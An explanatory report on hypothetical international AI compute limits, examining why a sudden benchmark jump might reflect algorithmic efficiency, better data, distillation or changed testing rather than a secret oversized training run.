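# Innocent explanations for sudden AI capability gains that look like secret large training runs

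## Compute limits and the argument from a capability jump to a secret training run

A compute limit is an agreed cap on how much computation a developer may use to train an AI model. States or companies might adopt one to slow the development of systems they consider dangerous. Each party would then want to know whether the others were complying, and test results are among the few things it could observe from outside. If a rival's results showed a jump, meaning a rise well above their earlier trend, the other parties might suspect that the rival had secretly trained a larger model than the agreement permits.

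Sometimes that suspicion will be right. But models also improve when developers find more efficient training methods, prepare better data or let a finished model work longer on each question, and scores can rise because someone ran the tests differently. An innocent explanation is a cause like these that doesn't breach the limit. To tell it from a breach, an observer needs to know how training works, what the limit measures and how a test score relates to that measure.

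### Training, use and the choice of compute as a measure

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token (roughly a word or part of a word) in text and other data. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on examples of good answers, or applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to success. After that, the parameters normally stay fixed while people use the model. Running the model also takes computation, called inference compute, and it takes more when the model reasons at length before answering.

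The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of the kind AI chips perform. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concede that an ideal agreement might restrict dangerous development directly, for instance by requiring international approval of a safety case. They judge the understanding of AI safety too immature for that, so they use the size of the pre-training run as a rough proxy for risk. This proxy is easier to monitor because training needs chips, which inspectors can count and few firms make. However, the limit constrains an input while the parties worry about an output, and the relation between the two changes as software improves.

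Estimating training compute is simple for anyone who knows the model. In guidelines for companies covered by the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2025) gives the usual approximation for large dense language models, those in which every parameter takes part in processing every token:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The factor of 6 comes from the operations each parameter requires per token, which are about two to compute the model's prediction and about four more to compute how to adjust that parameter. A model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) trained on 10 trillion tokens (10^13) therefore needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

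Another way to get the same total is to multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved. With the figures the Commission uses for Nvidia's H100 chip (989 trillion operations per second at peak, half of it achieved), 6 × 10^24 FLOP comes to about 3.4 million chip-hours, or four weeks on 5,000 chips. Both methods are approximate, and the Commission accepts any method that a company believes is accurate to within 30%.

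### Thresholds in law, and the absence of a ceiling

Two laws already use training compute as a threshold. The AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, treats a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as having "high impact capabilities" unless its provider shows otherwise. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of a model above the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider may also argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. The Commission must adjust the threshold when developments such as better algorithms make that necessary, so the drafters expected a fixed number of FLOP to produce more capable models over time.

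California's threshold is ten times higher. SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as the law firm Orrick explains in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Large developers of such models must publish a safety framework, make transparency disclosures and report critical incidents, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*. Because the thresholds trigger duties and don't cap training compute, a company that trains a model with 10^27 FLOP and meets these duties breaks neither law.

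No international ceiling on training compute is in force as of early December 2026. The closest recent diplomacy is between the United States and China. At their September summit in Washington, they agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents and on a dialogue about AI, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). In Shenzhen in November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). Neither reported agreement restricts how large a model either country may train. Some researchers have proposed a ceiling, but one such proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026), acknowledges that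 the political will for it is missing. A dispute over a broken ceiling is therefore hypothetical, and the figures below use an imaginary limit of 10^25 FLOP per model.

### How a test score becomes a compute figure

An outside observer of a secretive developer usually doesn't know a model's parameter count, its number of training tokens, or the chip-hours used to train it. Benchmark scores are easier to get, so the observer tries to estimate training compute from them.

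Single benchmarks are poorly suited to this purpose because a weak model and a very weak one both score near zero on a hard benchmark, and two strong models both score near 100% on an easy one. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) addressed this by combining around 40 benchmarks and around 200 models in one statistical model. It gives each AI model a single capability score and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. A model's expected result on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve. It is near the guessing rate when capability is far below difficulty and near 100% when capability is far above it. Results between these extremes are the most informative. Because different benchmarks were run on some of the same models, the method can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the public version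 of this measure.

The newsletter of Epoch AI, the research group that publishes the index, carries its writers' personal views. One post there describes the relation between such a score and training compute as roughly a straight line, provided that compute is on a logarithmic scale and the software stays the same. Every tenfold increase in compute then adds the same number of points:

S = a + b × log10(C)

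S is the score, and a and b are constants that the observer fits to models whose compute is known. Suppose, with invented numbers, that b is 10 points. A developer's declared model used 6 × 10^24 FLOP and scored 100, and its next model scores 110. Ten points correspond to a tenfold increase in compute, so the curve gives the new model an implied compute of 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is six times the imaginary limit.

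The calculation holds only for the old software. Better algorithms or data shift the whole line to the left, because the developer now reaches any given score with less compute. If the new software is g times as efficient, the new model performs as an old-style model with g times its compute would have done. The product g × C is the effective compute, and the equation becomes:

S = a + b × log10(g × C)

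The observer's estimate from the curve is this product of training compute and software efficiency. An estimate of 6 × 10^25 fits a secret run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP with unchanged software. It fits equally well a run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP, no larger than the last one, with software ten times as efficient. It also fits a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP with software three times as efficient, in which case the developer both broke the compute limit and improved its software. Measuring the score more precisely cannot distinguish these cases, because the score depends only on the product.

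Models have improved without using more training compute. According to the Epoch AI post, OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3, the company's large 2020 model, but does substantially better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Someone who estimated its compute from its score, using a curve from GPT-3's time, would have inferred a larger training run than the one that took place.

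The corresponding measure for a single innovation is its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have had to grow to give the same improvement without it. On the invented scale, a technique that adds 5 points has a compute-equivalent gain of 10^(5/10), or about 3.2. Davidson and colleagues (2023), whose estimates are among those listed in the Epoch AI post, usually put the gain from an individual post-training technique between 5 and 30. Gains multiply when the techniques do not overlap, so two modest gains of 3.2 each would account for the whole tenfold rise in the example.

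### The argument for a breach

With these terms the suspicious observer's case can be set out in full:

1. The developer's scores rose by a stated amount, here 10 points.
2. The scores reflect what training put into the model, and the old and new models took the tests on equal terms.
3. With the earlier software, a rise of that size needs more training compute than the limit allows, here 6 × 10^25 FLOP against 10^25.
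4. Software cannot have improved enough in the interval to make up the difference.

So the developer broke the limit.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts all four premises must accept the conclusion. Actual training compute is effective compute divided by g, so the example involves a breach only if g is below 6. An observer who can rule out a tenfold software gain but not a sixfold one has not yet shown a breach. Refuting a premise defeats the argument, but it does not show that the developer complied. In the mixed case, for example, there is a threefold software gain, but the training run still uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the limit.

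The rise in scores is usually the easiest premise to support. In simulated data, Ho and colleagues could reliably detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. But a claim about one developer rests on far fewer models. If most of the benchmarks were too easy for the new model, its capability is poorly determined, because many different values would produce scores near 100%. The earlier trend may come from three or four releases. And a developer that skips a release will seem to leap when it next publishes, even if it improved steadily.

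Ho and colleagues warn that capability estimates vary with how a model is evaluated, and that developers can optimise a model for particular benchmarks without making it better generally. The new model may have had longer to think, better tools or several attempts at each question. It may also have seen some of the questions during training. None of this requires a larger training run, but it has a large effect on the compute estimate because the scale is logarithmic. If 8 of the 10 points came from changed testing, the remaining 2 imply a factor of about 1.6, and the estimate falls from 6 × 10^25 to 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the limit.

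Developers often don't disclose training compute for the models that matter most, so observers fit the line relating scores to compute using few data points, some of which are themselves estimates. A small error in the slope then becomes a larger error in the implied compute. If scores rise 12.5 points per tenfold increase in compute instead of 10, the same jump implies 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP; if they rise 8 points, it implies 1.1 × 10^26. The line may also bend, or become steeper when an innovation works better in larger runs.

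Estimates of training compute based on capability also depend on which developer's models are used for comparison. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4. According to the Epoch AI post, GPT-5 performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. An observer who estimated GPT-5's compute from Grok 4's would therefore have overestimated it about fivefold. If the difference were treated as one month of progress, it would compound to an improvement of 5^12, or about 240 million times, per year. The post presents this figure as a warning about method and expresses doubt that the gap reflects software progress at all.

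The argument is weakest in assuming a limit on software progress, at least over long intervals. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year, which would by itself bring the example down to the compute limit in twelve months. An Epoch AI post offers a personal best guess of tenfold, with an 80% credible interval from 2 to 50. Over three months, however, a sixfold annual pace gives only a factor of 1.6, and even a fiftyfold pace gives less than 3. A jump that needs a sixfold gain in three months is therefore odd, and an observer would be right to ask about it.

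Such a jump would be odd but still possible, because the annual rates are averages over many developers. One developer's improvements can arrive all at once when it puts two years of accumulated research into a single new model. The relevant interval is the time between when the developer settled the old model's design and when it settled the new one's, and release dates are a poor guide to either. Existing estimates also cover post-training badly, because developers publish little about what they spend on it.

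### What the limit covers

Whether an explanation is innocent depends on which operations count towards C, and people may disagree about that. The European Commission's guidelines contain the most detailed list so far, although the Commission wrote them for a reporting duty rather than a ceiling. Their general rule is that providers must count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The table applies the guidelines to an invented model whose developer used a larger "teacher" model to produce some of the training material.

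| Activity | FLOP | Running total | Counts under the Commission's guidelines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 2 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data | 1 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | Yes, including samples the developer threw away |
| Training the teacher model | 3 × 10^25 | 3.9 × 10^25 | No, when used for distillation |
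| Exploratory experiments | 2 × 10^25 | 5.9 × 10^25 | No |

By the Commission's count, this model used 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under a ceiling of 10^25. If the teacher's training also counted, the total would be almost four times the ceiling. The teacher would itself break the ceiling if the developer trained it while the agreement applied, but it might predate the agreement or belong to a company outside it. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and the Epoch AI post notes that people who measure its efficiency typically count only the smaller model's compute and leave out the larger one's. Some of the apparent software progress therefore comes from compute used elsewhere.

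A compute limit could also apply only to pre-training. Scher and Thiergart built their verification scheme around pre-training and added that later agreements may have to cover post-training or inference. Under a limit on pre-training alone, a developer could use ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as for the original run and still comply. That compute would count toward California's 10^26 threshold, which according to Orrick covers the original run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications.

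Experiments are the hardest use of compute to classify. The Commission does not count compute that improves a model only through lessons learnt by humans, such as research that leads to a more efficient training technique. By contrast, Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of compute that AI companies use for capabilities research and development, for example at 15%, and having auditors verify how the companies divide up their compute. Under that cap, a developer with a small final training run could truthfully attribute its capability jump to a better algorithm and still be in breach, because the experiments that found the algorithm used too much of its compute.

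## More efficient training algorithms

The suspicious observer's last premise is that software cannot have improved enough to explain the jump. Judging this premise requires knowing how quickly training algorithms improve and whether they would keep improving at that pace once training runs stopped growing. Published estimates of the pace differ by more than a factor of ten, so the same jump can look routine under one estimate and suspicious under another.

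### Where the savings come from

In each training step, the model predicts tokens, the training program measures the average error of the predictions, called the loss, and a rule called the optimiser uses it to make small changes to the parameters. A developer can reach the same loss with less compute by doing less arithmetic per token or by improving the model more with each token.

Mixture-of-experts models do less arithmetic than dense models, which use every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small routing network selects a few of them for each token. The N in C ≈ 6 × N × D is then the number of active parameters, which can be a small fraction of the total. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared two models trained on the same trillion tokens: a dense model with 6.1 billion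 parameters, and a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which only 0.85 billion were active for any token. By the formula, the dense model took about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP and the mixture-of-experts model about 5.1 × 10^21, a seventh as much. The mixture-of-experts model finished with a lower loss and did slightly better on benchmarks. An observer who estimated its compute from its scores, using a curve fitted to dense models, would overestimate it by a factor of about seven.

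A developer can also save compute without changing the architecture, by better dividing its compute budget between a larger model and more training data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan advised increasing the data more slowly than the parameters. In 2022, a DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann found that the two should grow in equal proportion, so that a hundredfold larger budget goes to ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens. This is called the Chinchilla rule, after the model DeepMind trained with it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) attribute the Kaplan team's error partly to its use of small models and incomplete parameter counts. They calculate that the correction made almost no difference at the sizes Kaplan's team had tested, but improved efficiency about 3.7x at the training budgets of 2023. A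 developer that had followed the old rule could have gained that factor in its next model by changing only the number of parameters and the number of training tokens.

Some well-known efficiency improvements don't reduce the FLOP used in training. FlashAttention, for example, speeds up training by reorganising part of the calculation so that chips spend less time moving data. Such improvements don't explain how a model got better within a limit counted in FLOP, but they could help a developer cheat. If a developer raises the share of peak speed that its chips achieve from 40% to 60%, the same chips perform 1.5 times as many operations per hour, so it could exceed the limit with fewer chip-hours than an inspector expected.

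### Compute multipliers and sudden steps

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei (2025) calls these improvements "compute multipliers", another name for compute-equivalent gains. He writes that every leading AI company regularly finds them, and that they are often small (about 1.2x), sometimes medium-sized (about 2x) and occasionally very large (about 10x). He adds that companies keep spending as much as before and get a better model, so a new multiplier tends to show up as a higher score.

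On the invented scale used above, where a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, a 1.2x multiplier adds 0.8 points and a 2x multiplier adds 3. A single 10x multiplier accounts for the whole 10-point jump, and so do two 2x multipliers and five 1.2x multipliers introduced in the same model, since 2² × 1.2⁵ is almost exactly 10. If the developer had released a model after each of the seven improvements, the observer would have seen a fairly smooth climb.

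Most improvements seem to be small. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips, and contestants document every record. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), finds that the vast majority of records in the contest's medium-sized track beat the previous one by a modest factor. If companies' research looks similar, an innocent jump is more likely to come from a year of small improvements arriving together than from one large discovery.

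However, multiplying the separate gains overstates the total gain from such a bundle. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the changes they had tested one at a time, they measured a 7.9x gain, while the product of the individual gains was 21.7x. On a logarithmic scale, the combined gain was a third smaller than expected. If the seven multipliers in the example overlapped as much, they would deliver about 4.7x instead of 10x. The developer needs at least 6x to be under the limit, so improvements that seem to explain the jump might prove too small when tested together.

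### Estimates of the yearly rate

Most estimates of software progress come from one of two methods. In the simpler one, the analyst picks a level of capability and finds the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The analyst then plots their compute on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a line. The slope gives the yearly fall in the compute needed for that level. The other method uses data from many models at once to fit an equation that relates capability to compute and time.

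Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and others took the statistical approach in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), for a while the standard reference, and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or fell nearly threefold each year. This estimate is now mainly of historical interest. It covers only pre-training and stops before reasoning models appeared, and a later recalculation, reported in the Epoch AI post, has a 95% interval from 1.5x to 64x. The equation also assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given date. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

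More recent estimates are mostly higher. The 6x yearly figure from Ho and colleagues, given earlier, rises to about 9x when they look only at the models with the best algorithms, with estimates ranging from 3x to 40x. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) fitted lines to models from 2023 to 2025 and got 16x or 60x a year, depending on whether the figure is the median across capability levels or a weighted average.

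The main objection to Scher's figure was that it rested on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Meta and xAI are widely believed to have used a lot of compute on these models to make up for inefficient methods, so the next developer to match them would look unusually efficient. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell from 57x to 44x and the median stayed at 16x, so the objection as stated was mostly wrong. But the method is still fragile. One of the capability levels gives an implausible rate of 30,000x a year, according to the Epoch AI post. Scher guessed 20x for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

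Scher's figure is also about catching up, which means reaching a capability that another model already has. Catching up should be easier than advancing the frontier, because the developer knows the goal is achievable and can borrow published methods or learn from the stronger model's outputs. The catch-up rate is the right comparison if the suspected developer's jump brought it level with models that others released a year ago, and even a large gain would not be surprising in that case. If the jump took the developer past everyone else, the observer should use a lower rate.

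Anson Ho, who led both statistical studies, wrote the Epoch AI post in February 2026. His tenfold best guess, given earlier, is a judgement based on reviewing this literature, and he tries to include post-training in it. He thinks the individual studies are too weak to support any exact number, but trusts the broad conclusion of "several times per year" because different methods support it.

Other reviews haven't narrowed the range much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites 2x to 6x a year, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites 3x to 60x. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) pools four estimates into a central rate equivalent to about 2.5x a year. That rate is weighted mostly toward the compute needed to run models, so it isn't directly comparable, but Tadepalli also notes that the sources disagree by an order of magnitude.

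### Gains that grow with the size of the run

At 10x a year, six years of progress make training a million times as efficient. Ho finds this hard to reconcile with the modest differences between GPT-2, from 2019, and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the missing improvements by running ablations, experiments in which researchers remove or replace one component of a model and measure how much more compute it then needs to reach the same loss. They tested optimisers, activation functions, normalisation and other components that changed over the past decade. Most of the changes improved efficiency by less than 2x, and all of them together by less than 10x. Adding other researchers' estimates for the components they hadn't tested still left the total under 100x, compared with the 22,000x that the 2024 study had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

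Their explanation is that a few innovations are scale-dependent, meaning the efficiency gain grows with the size of the training run. The most important is the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, which replaced an older design, the LSTM, after 2017. In their experiments, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a high loss, which a small training run can reach, and 29 times as efficient at a lower one. They extrapolate to the larger budgets of 2023 (1.3 × 10^22 FLOP) and estimate a 352x gain from the switch to early Transformers. The Chinchilla correction adds 3.7x and everything else 2.6x, for a total of about 3,360x. The Transformer and Chinchilla changes, which are both scale-dependent, account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale.

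A yearly rate of efficiency improvement can reflect larger models rather than new algorithms. Suppose a developer switched from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and then only trained larger models. Its efficiency measured against an LSTM would rise every year, even though nobody had invented anything since the switch. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example with mixture-of-experts models. Measured against LSTMs, the efficiency of a series of ever larger models grows by 63% a year, but measured against dense Transformers it doesn't grow at all. In a dispute over a sudden jump, the comparison is with the developer's own previous model, which almost certainly was already a Transformer, so the gain from switching to Transformers can't explain the jump.

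Direct measurements at small scale also give low rates of improvement. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) trained models with the published recipes of each year from 2019 to 2025, using at most 10^19 FLOP per run. Changes to the model and optimiser improved efficiency by 3.7x in total, or 1.24x a year, and better data accounted for a larger gain. Gundlach finds an efficiency gain of about 1.6x a year in the NanoGPT speedrun, where contestants may not change the data.

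Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, comes to a similar view by sorting progress into five kinds. He estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm, beyond the Transformer itself, have made training less than 10x more efficient since 2018, or about 30% a year. Methods for handling long texts are another kind, which he doesn't try to quantify. Tuning for particular hardware takes a lot of work, and its gains are limited because no chip can exceed its peak speed. Better data also improves efficiency, but he doesn't know by how much. The last kind includes changes such as reinforcement learning for reasoning, which he thinks don't fit on an efficiency scale.

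Byrnes, who describes himself as far from an expert on training language models, also doubts Amodei's guess that progress is now about 4x a year, which would come to 16,000x over seven years. One reader replied that Amodei had only been describing the current rate. Byrnes suspects some double counting. If a company buys more chips, loses efficiency because they are harder to coordinate and then recovers it, it might record the recovery as a compute multiplier, although the only lasting change is that it has more chips. Another reader listed more than a dozen methods in recent Chinese models that Gundlach's team had never tested, and one member answered that these methods fell outside the period the team was studying.

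The Epoch AI post says that scale-dependence is probably important, but notes that the experiments used between 10^13 and 10^18 FLOP, while the conclusions concern runs of about 10^23. The strength of the effect could change over those five orders of magnitude. The post also notes that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent algorithms can't easily explain. Gundlach and colleagues report that the two innovations still account for most of the gain if the measured difference in scaling is off by 25% either way. They may have understated the effect, since they treat the advantage of mixture-of-experts as a constant 2x, while Tian and colleagues found that it grows with the compute budget and exceeded 7x in their test.

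The low rates from small experiments have the same weakness as the extrapolation. A run of 10^19 FLOP is a million times smaller than the hypothetical limit of 10^25, so an innovation that helps only in large runs would not show up in it. The experiments make it hard to believe that ordinary architecture tweaks improve efficiency by anything like 10x a year, but they can't rule out a large multiplier at 10^25 FLOP.

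### Two years under a fixed ceiling

Suppose every developer obeys a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP. If software keeps improving at its previous pace, a model trained at the ceiling two years later would perform like one trained with more compute and the software available when the ceiling took effect. At Ho's best guess of 10x a year, the equivalent compute is 100 times higher, so a compliant model would look as if its developer had used 10^27 FLOP. At the ends of his interval, 2x and 50x a year, it is 4 or 2,500 times higher. This is why *The Closing Window* concludes that the training threshold would have to come down over time.

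But these rates come from a period when training runs grew quickly, by about 5x a year for the largest models according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If a method's gain doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, then while runs grow 5x a year, its gain grows about 1.6x a year without any further research. Once runs stop growing, that part of the yearly improvement disappears, and only new methods can raise efficiency.

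Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* roughly estimates the slowdown, using larger totals than those in the current version of Gundlach's paper. The compute needed for a given loss halved about every 7 months with training compute growing as it did from 2017 to 2025, but would have halved about every 13 months if training compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. The table applies the same proportional slowdown to the three rates and gives the time needed for a sixfold gain, the minimum that would clear the developer in the example.

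| Yearly rate before the ceiling | Gain after two years, same pace | Gain after two years, slowed | Time to a sixfold gain, same pace | Time to a sixfold gain, slowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 4x | 2x | 31 months | 58 months |
| 10x | 100x | 12x | 9 months | 17 months |
| 50x | 2,500x | 68x | 5½ months | 10 months |

If the jump came a year after the developer's last model, the sixfold gain in the middle row is about what one would expect at the old pace. At the slower pace, it is five months early, which gives the observer some reason to be suspicious, though a developer can easily be five months ahead of the average.

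The slowdown could be larger than the table assumes. Forethought notes that almost all of the progress at 10^18 FLOP came from the switch to the Transformer, which can't happen twice. Without that switch, the halving time would be far longer than 13 months. The slowdown could also be smaller, because the calculation covers only pre-training loss. Forethought expects the gains from reinforcement learning to depend on scale, but no one has measured how strongly. The 13-month figure is also for runs of 10^18 FLOP, and a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP would allow methods that are useless at 10^18.

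Past data also may not settle the matter. Forethought suggests picturing algorithms in pools, each of which opens only once training runs are large enough. What researchers found in the earlier pools then reveals little about the next one, which could be richer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the possibility that the field has produced algorithms suited to large runs because everyone expected runs to keep growing. Under a lasting limit, researchers might instead develop methods that make better use of small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. I wouldn't expect this to restore the old pace fully, but it makes a jump some years into an agreement weaker evidence of a secret training run than the slowed columns imply.

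### How much compute the research needs

A ceiling on each model's training compute doesn't directly restrict experiments, but it would slow progress if researchers could only discover better algorithms in runs above it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and adds up the compute for the experiments in each original paper. The experiments behind the Transformer used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, 250,000 times less than the hypothetical ceiling. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no FLOP because they were faster ways of carrying out the same mathematics. About half of the innovations would still have been within reach if researchers had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to hardware no more powerful than eight H100 chips.

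These figures leave out failed experiments and later work to check that an idea still helps in a large model. Both may take much more compute than the published experiments. Barnett also covers only the pre-training of openly documented models. But the researchers he studied had plenty of compute and little reason to save it, so some could probably have used less.

Checking ideas at scale is the more serious difficulty. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes a University of Chicago team's tests on a model of about 165 million parameters, where three improvements that work at any size gave a combined gain of 3.5x. But the team's literature review suggested that the largest advances, worth 10x to 50x or more, show little benefit in small models and may make them worse. A researcher who can't run large experiments might therefore discard the best ideas. The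 researcher Tom Davidson disagrees, arguing that people can extrapolate from smaller experiments and that progress hasn't slowed even though very few groups can afford frontier-scale runs. Josephson replies that the "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is enough to spot a promising idea before a full run.

For a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP, both positions lead to much the same conclusion. A company could run tests of 10^23 or 10^24 FLOP, far larger than the Chicago team's, and stay well below the limit. Barnett finds that the compute behind new innovations has been growing about 2.5x a year, excluding those that needed almost none. If that continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP of experiments, only a tenth of what the ceiling allows for a single model. A developer's claim to have found a large multiplier while obeying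 such a limit is therefore believable. It would be harder to believe under an agreement that also capped research compute at a low level, where a run of 10^24 FLOP might use up the whole allowance.

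## Better training data and learning from other models

The formula C ≈ 6 × N × D counts training tokens without regard to their content. Training on a trillion tokens of spam takes as much compute as training on a trillion tokens of good textbooks and produces a far worse model, so a developer can raise a model's scores within the compute limit by using better data. The developer can also have a stronger model write some of the data. Part of the new model's capability then comes from an earlier training run, whose compute may not be included in the new model's total.

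### Why the choice of text matters

Much of the text for pre-training comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages full of spam, menus and near-copies. Developers filter it by deleting duplicates and using a small classifier to pick out useful pages. DCLM-Baseline, an open dataset that researchers often use for comparison, keeps only about 1% of the archive, according to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026). Compute limits how many tokens a developer can train on, and filtering means those tokens come from better pages.

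Developers also choose how much of the training text is code, mathematics, encyclopaedia articles and so on. Models improve mostly at tasks that resemble their training text. In one test in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a model trained on pages resembling a common-sense benchmark scored 29% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. A model of the same size, trained on the same number of tokens from pages resembling MMLU, scored 53%.

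Some kinds of text are scarce on the web, such as an expert's full reasoning about a hard medical or programming problem, so companies pay specialists to write them. They also use models to produce synthetic data, such as clearer rewordings of web pages or new exercises with solutions. In Nemotron-CC, another open dataset, 1.9 trillion of the 6.3 trillion tokens are web text that a model rephrased. The best pages were rewritten in five different styles so that a small supply of good text would yield more training data.

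### Experiments that change only the data

*DataComp-LM* (2024) gave researchers a way to compare datasets under controlled conditions. It reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on its dataset, DCLM-Baseline, scored 64% on MMLU, 6.6 points better than the previous best model built on open data, with 40% less compute. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored only two points higher and used 6.6 times as much compute.

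The 2025 experiment trained over 500 models to compare ways of selecting data. Its new method scores web pages by how closely they resemble example questions from ten standard benchmarks. The researchers measured this for a sample of 10 million pages, then trained a classifier to predict the score for every page in the pool. The table compares models with 7 billion parameters, each trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which takes about 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

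| Data used from the same pool | Average on the ten benchmarks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 63.3 | 54.6 |
| Top tenth by the DCLM-Baseline filter | 64.8 | 63.1 |
| Top tenth by similarity to 39 other benchmarks | 65.0 | 63.1 |
| Top tenth by similarity to the ten benchmarks | 66.5 | 62.6 |

The last method has a compute-equivalent gain of 4.7x over unfiltered data, which equals 6.7 points on the invented scale used above. However, any developer whose scores could start a dispute has almost certainly been filtering its data for years. The gain over the best existing filters is 1.8x to 2.8x, or 2.6 to 4.5 points, depending on the filter and the data pool. A better filter could therefore explain up to almost half of the 10-point jump, and its full effect would appear at once when the developer trains its next model on the new dataset.

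Some of the gain comes from specialisation. On the 39 other benchmarks, the model tuned to the ten averaged 44.2, while DCLM-Baseline averaged 46.3. The gain over unfiltered data ranges from 1.8x on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, to 10.4x on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. An observer who relied on ARC-Easy alone would overestimate the training compute about tenfold. Leaked test questions don't seem to be the cause, since removing pages that overlapped with the tests changed the average by only 0.2 points.

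It's less clear how much filtering helps in larger runs. In the same experiment, the best share of the pool to keep grew with compute, from about 3% at 10^20 FLOP to 30% at 10^23. Mohri and colleagues tested the extreme case by training on small samples of Common Crawl until the models stopped improving or the researchers ran out of compute. With enough parameters and passes over the text, models trained on unfiltered text beat those trained with any of five filters. Even pages with their words shuffled eventually helped.

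But by their extrapolation, the whole archive would only beat the filtered version they compared it with at around 10^30 FLOP, 100,000 times the imaginary ceiling of 10^25. Under such a ceiling, selecting data would still help developers. They could also repeat good pages rather than run out. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) found in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* that up to ten passes over a heavily filtered dataset can beat a single pass over the ten times larger set it came from.

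### How much of software progress is data

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really data progress. His case, as Anson Ho describes it in a February Epoch AI post, is that developers have moved from messy web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text, aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. Developers also spend heavily on data. Surge AI, a training data supplier, had revenue of over $1 billion in 2025. Millidge also points to Microsoft's small Phi models, which relied heavily on synthetic text and did well for their size.

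Ho partly agrees. He thinks data may account for most of the gains, and he finds the argument from synthetic data and distillation the strongest. Better data also seems to him to explain the most recent year of progress better than scale-dependent algorithms do. His main doubt is that some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress. His own earlier statistical work attributed most progress to more efficient use of data, but he gives this little weight because small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result.

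Direct estimates of data's contribution are modest. Gundlach and colleagues took a figure of about 3x for improved datasets from earlier literature without testing it. In Patel and Han's experiments, described above, the gain from data between 2019 and 2025 was larger than the 3.7x gain from better models and optimisers. These results support Millidge on the relative importance of data, at least in small runs, but they don't show that data has improved quickly enough to produce a sixfold gain in a year.

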